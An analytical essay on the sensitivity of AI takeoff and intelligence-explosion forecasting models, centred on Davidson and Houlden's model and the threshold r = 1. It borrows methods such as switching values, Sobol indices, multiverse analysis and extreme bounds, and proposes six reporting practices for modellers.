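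Davidson answered that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it tries to estimate each input in several ways. But Davidson conceded that this part of the ceiling was especially ungrounded, because it came from knowledgeable people's guesses, and that the range was probably too narrow. An earlier draft had contained more warnings, which reviewers thought excessive. Davidson added several warnings in response, including one at the top of the paper, and deleted the word "exactly" from the paper's stated aim of analysing how dramatic the explosion would be.

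Davidson would keep the simulation because it lets readers see what the guesses imply and substitute their own. That seems right, since vaguer guesses would have been no better founded and much harder to criticise.

The added warnings are fair, but readers cannot tell from them which results to distrust. Another exchange made that clearer. A second reader noticed that the listed gains beyond human learning came to 14 orders of magnitude at the top end, not the 12 the paper gave, and questioned the decision to cut the figure to ten. Davidson reran the simulation with 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly moved, but the chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of fifteen years in four months went from almost zero to about 10 per cent. The extreme results therefore depend heavily on the guessed ceiling, while the best-known result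 is barely affected by it.

### What interactive models leave fixed

Several groups have published interactive versions of their models so readers can replace the inputs they doubt. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* does this for Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model. It also summarises 10,000 simulated runs under the standard assumptions, and does the same with more aggressive assumptions about how much computing advanced AI would require.

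*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) warns that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Readers can change these values on the website, which has five main sliders for the most influential parameters. They can also make the time horizon grow exponentially instead of faster than exponentially, which changes the form of an equation, not just a number in it.

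However, readers cannot use sliders to test what a model's equations leave out. Davidson and Houlden's tool accepts any starting value of r, but the model behind it fixes the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, σ, at 1. A reader who suspects that scarce computing power would hold back AI researchers therefore cannot test that with the tool. The model also makes r fall in a straight line as software approaches its ceiling.

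Some tools cover only one regime. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much automation would speed up software progress if r were below 1 and computing power kept growing at a constant rate. The feedback loop multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8, and 20 when it is 0.95. Davidson's quick best guesses for the inputs give software progress 3.3 times as fast as today's, or AI progress about 2.1 times as fast if software accounts for half of it. At r = 1 the formula divides by zero, and the reader has to switch to a different model. Neither tool shows how likely it is that the reader has picked the right one.

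### Borrowed methods

Other fields have ways to test whether a conclusion is fragile. The simplest is to calculate switching values, which the UK Treasury recommends in the Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending. A switching value is how far an input would have to move to change the recommendation.

When discussing policy, Tadepalli comes close to reporting how far a parameter is from its threshold. In the model, a cap on efficiency progress would rule out an explosion if it lowered the efficiency returns by about 6 per cent from their central value. No existing estimate is accurate to within 6 per cent, so the central value is weak evidence about whether the returns are high enough for an explosion.

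In Davidson and Houlden's model, with the other inputs at their medians, AI makes three years of progress in one year if r starts at about 0.99 or more. This value is close to the threshold between regimes only by coincidence. It rises to about 1.27 if automation initially speeds up software progress fourfold instead of eightfold, and falls to about 0.82 if the speed-up is sixteenfold. The headline result and the regime therefore change at different values of r.

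A variance-based analysis, such as Tadepalli's Sobol indices, shows which unknown input matters most. In a rough calculation for Davidson and Houlden's model, where the outcome is whether a run brings three years of progress in one year, r has an index of about 0.7 and the initial speed-up about 0.05. Accelerating and fading runs cancel out, so the headline probability is almost the same with and without the feedback loop, and comparing the two would hide r's importance. Better evidence about r would narrow this forecast much more than better evidence about the speed-up.

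Andrea Saltelli and colleagues argue for what they call sensitivity auditing, in which the auditor examines the numbers and also looks for hidden assumptions, precision that the inputs cannot support, and mathematics that serves mainly to impress. The reader who objected to Davidson and Houlden's paper was in effect doing this. An auditor would also notice if an interval reported in an endnote crossed a threshold.

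In specification curves and multiverse analysis, two closely related methods, the analyst runs every reasonable combination of the defensible choices behind an estimate and shows all the results. Davidson's median r of 1.2, for example, starts from an estimate for computer vision and applies five adjustments. The table varies the starting field and the most uncertain adjustment, which is how many doublings of AI copies one doubling of training efficiency is worth. It holds the other four adjustments fixed.

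| Starting estimate | Worth 1.7 doublings | Worth 2 | Worth 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Computer vision, 1.4 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Language models, 1.89 | 1.38 | 1.62 | 2.03 |

Davidson designed the adjustments for computer vision, so the other two rows are only rough. But all three results below 1 come from chess, and changing the adjustment never moves a row across the threshold. Whether a result is above or below 1 therefore depends on the choice of field, which is hard to see from a single chain of adjustments that ends at 1.2.

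In the 1980s the economist Edward Leamer proposed a stricter test, called extreme-bounds analysis. It keeps only the highest and lowest results, and if they support different conclusions, the finding counts as fragile. The highest and lowest results for r here are 2.03 and 0.60, so "r is above 1" fails the test. But one eccentric choice can make any finding fail. Ross Levine and David Renelt applied the test to explanations of economic growth in 1992, and very few passed. Xavier Sala-i-Martin later argued for looking at the whole distribution of results instead. The full table is more informative than its two extremes for r, because nobody can agree on which choices are eccentric.

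In scenario discovery, analysts, many of them at the RAND Corporation, simulate a plan in thousands of possible futures and use an algorithm to find the combinations of inputs under which it fails. Suppose that a plan fails if AI makes three years of progress in one. The switching values above then mark where the plan starts to fail. At an r of 0.9, it fails if the initial speed-up is sixteenfold but not if it is fourfold, so an early-warning system for this plan would have to track both r and the initial speed-up.

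### A proposed standard

The six reporting practices below are proposals based on these methods and the published examples. Each responds to something that went well or badly in a real model.

1. **State the threshold and what happens on each side of it.** Chan and colleagues do this for r in plain language. They should also have said there that their intervals cross it.
2. **Give the probability of each regime under several priors.** Davidson and Houlden give one figure, about 60 per cent, for the chance that progress accelerates at first. That figure depends heavily on the prior.
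3. **Report the results separately for each regime.** In the AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs gave a 38 per cent chance that better research taste alone would sustain acceleration. The median run, in which it did not, still went from automated coding to superintelligence in five years. Readers need both facts to avoid taking "no singularity" to mean "no hurry".
4. **Vary the equations as well as the parameters.** When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved by three to five years. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, better modelling of how AI speeds up research changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence did.
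5. **Name the observation that would move the estimate across the threshold.** Tadepalli identifies the rate of efficiency progress as the most valuable thing to measure, and notes that the available figures for it cover a different period from the figures for research staff.
6. **Say whether any decision changes.** Chan and colleagues recommend both reporting requirements and tools for slowing automated research. Reporting would be useful even if r turned out to be 0.8, whereas the case for slowing research is stronger if r is above 1. They do not sort their recommendations in this way.

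### The standard applied to Davidson and Houlden's model

The threshold is r = 1 when AI takes over the research. Progress then accelerates for a while before slowing if r is above 1, and slows from the first day if r is below 1.

The chance that r starts above 1 is 58 per cent under Davidson and Houlden's own prior, 81 per cent if r is uniformly distributed, and 33 per cent if 1/r is uniformly distributed. The choice of prior also changes their headline result, the chance of three years of progress in one year, which is 57 per cent under their own prior, about 80 per cent if r is uniform, and about a third if 1/r is uniform.

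The next table splits the original results by regime, using approximate calculations with the model's formula.

| Outcome | r starts below 1 (42% of runs) | r starts above 1 (58% of runs) | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress within 1 year | 11% | 90% | 57% |
| 10 years within 1 year | 0% | 31% | 18% |
| 3 years within 4 months | 1% | 70% | 41% |
| 10 years within 4 months | 0% | 21% | 12% |

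The 57 per cent figure applies to neither regime. If r starts below 1, a year brings only about seven years of progress, even with the largest speed-up and the most favourable values of the other inputs.

The two columns differ so much because r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 and most runs are far from the threshold, not because anything dramatic happens at r = 1.

Davidson and Houlden tried two changes to the equations, one for retraining and one for a gradual build-up of automation, and neither overturned the main result. Changing σ, which the simulation never varies, could overturn it. With the central inputs, lowering σ from 1 to 0.83, the bottom of the range Davidson considers most likely, cuts progress in the first year from 4.4 years' worth to 1.1. The assumption about σ could therefore affect the main result as much as the whole range of r does.

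Evidence on two questions would therefore be especially valuable. The first is how many extra AI copies a gain in training efficiency is worth, which is the adjustment varied in the table of estimates above. The second is whether useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, which company records might show. If experiments do have to grow this way, σ would matter more than r.

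Whether crossing the threshold at r = 1 changes a decision depends on how much risk the decision-maker will accept. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and would come too late if AI made three years of progress in that year. Someone who will accept a 5 per cent chance of failure should start before AI research is automated, because waiting carries an 11 per cent chance of failure even if r is below 1. Someone who will accept 20 per cent can wait if r is below 1 but not if it is above, and so has a reason to seek better estimates of r.

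An abstract could report the dependence on r in one sentence: "Assuming that scarce computing power does not hold research back, the chance of three years of progress in one year is about 90 per cent if r starts above 1 and about 11 per cent if it starts below 1, and the evidence does not show which is true."

### Objections to the standard

A minister may find two numbers less useful than one and put off the decision, but a single number can also cause delay, because critics can always attack the assumption behind it. The sixth practice helps most to prevent such delays. In the safeguard example, the cautious planner can stop arguing about r.

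Separate results also make selective quotation easier. A campaigner for a pause could cite the 90 per cent, and an opponent could cite the 11 per cent. Modellers can make this harder by always printing the two figures together. Modellers who try dozens of variants may also be tempted to feature the convenient ones. Choosing the variants in advance and publishing all of them would limit this. Lifland did something similar when quantifying an intuition about time horizons without first checking how the answer would affect the forecast.

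The standard cannot fully guard against a mistake that every variant may share, because the variants could then all give the same wrong answer. All the versions of Davidson and Houlden's model reduce software to a single number, and none represents the data that AI systems learn from. When a reader asked where AI researchers would find more data after using up the internet, Davidson agreed that this omission was one of the biggest weaknesses of the model, and of most thinking about an intelligence explosion.

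Forecasters can partly allow for such mistakes. Lifland's inputs to the AI Futures Model gave a median date of late 2030 for automated coding. Lifland moved the median to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of data, and moved the date by which automated coding was 90 per cent likely from 2062 to 2085. Lifland chose the size of the adjustment by judgement, but publishing the model's output alongside the adjusted forecast shows readers how much of the final date came from each.

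A different kind of evidence would be more useful. In an online discussion of *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, a commenter doubted that better estimates of r were the right goal. They suggested studying the real tasks that AI would have to take over, and how quickly AI is overcoming specific obstacles such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty in learning on the job. This work would not produce a value for r, but it could reveal a bottleneck that every variant of the growth law leaves out.
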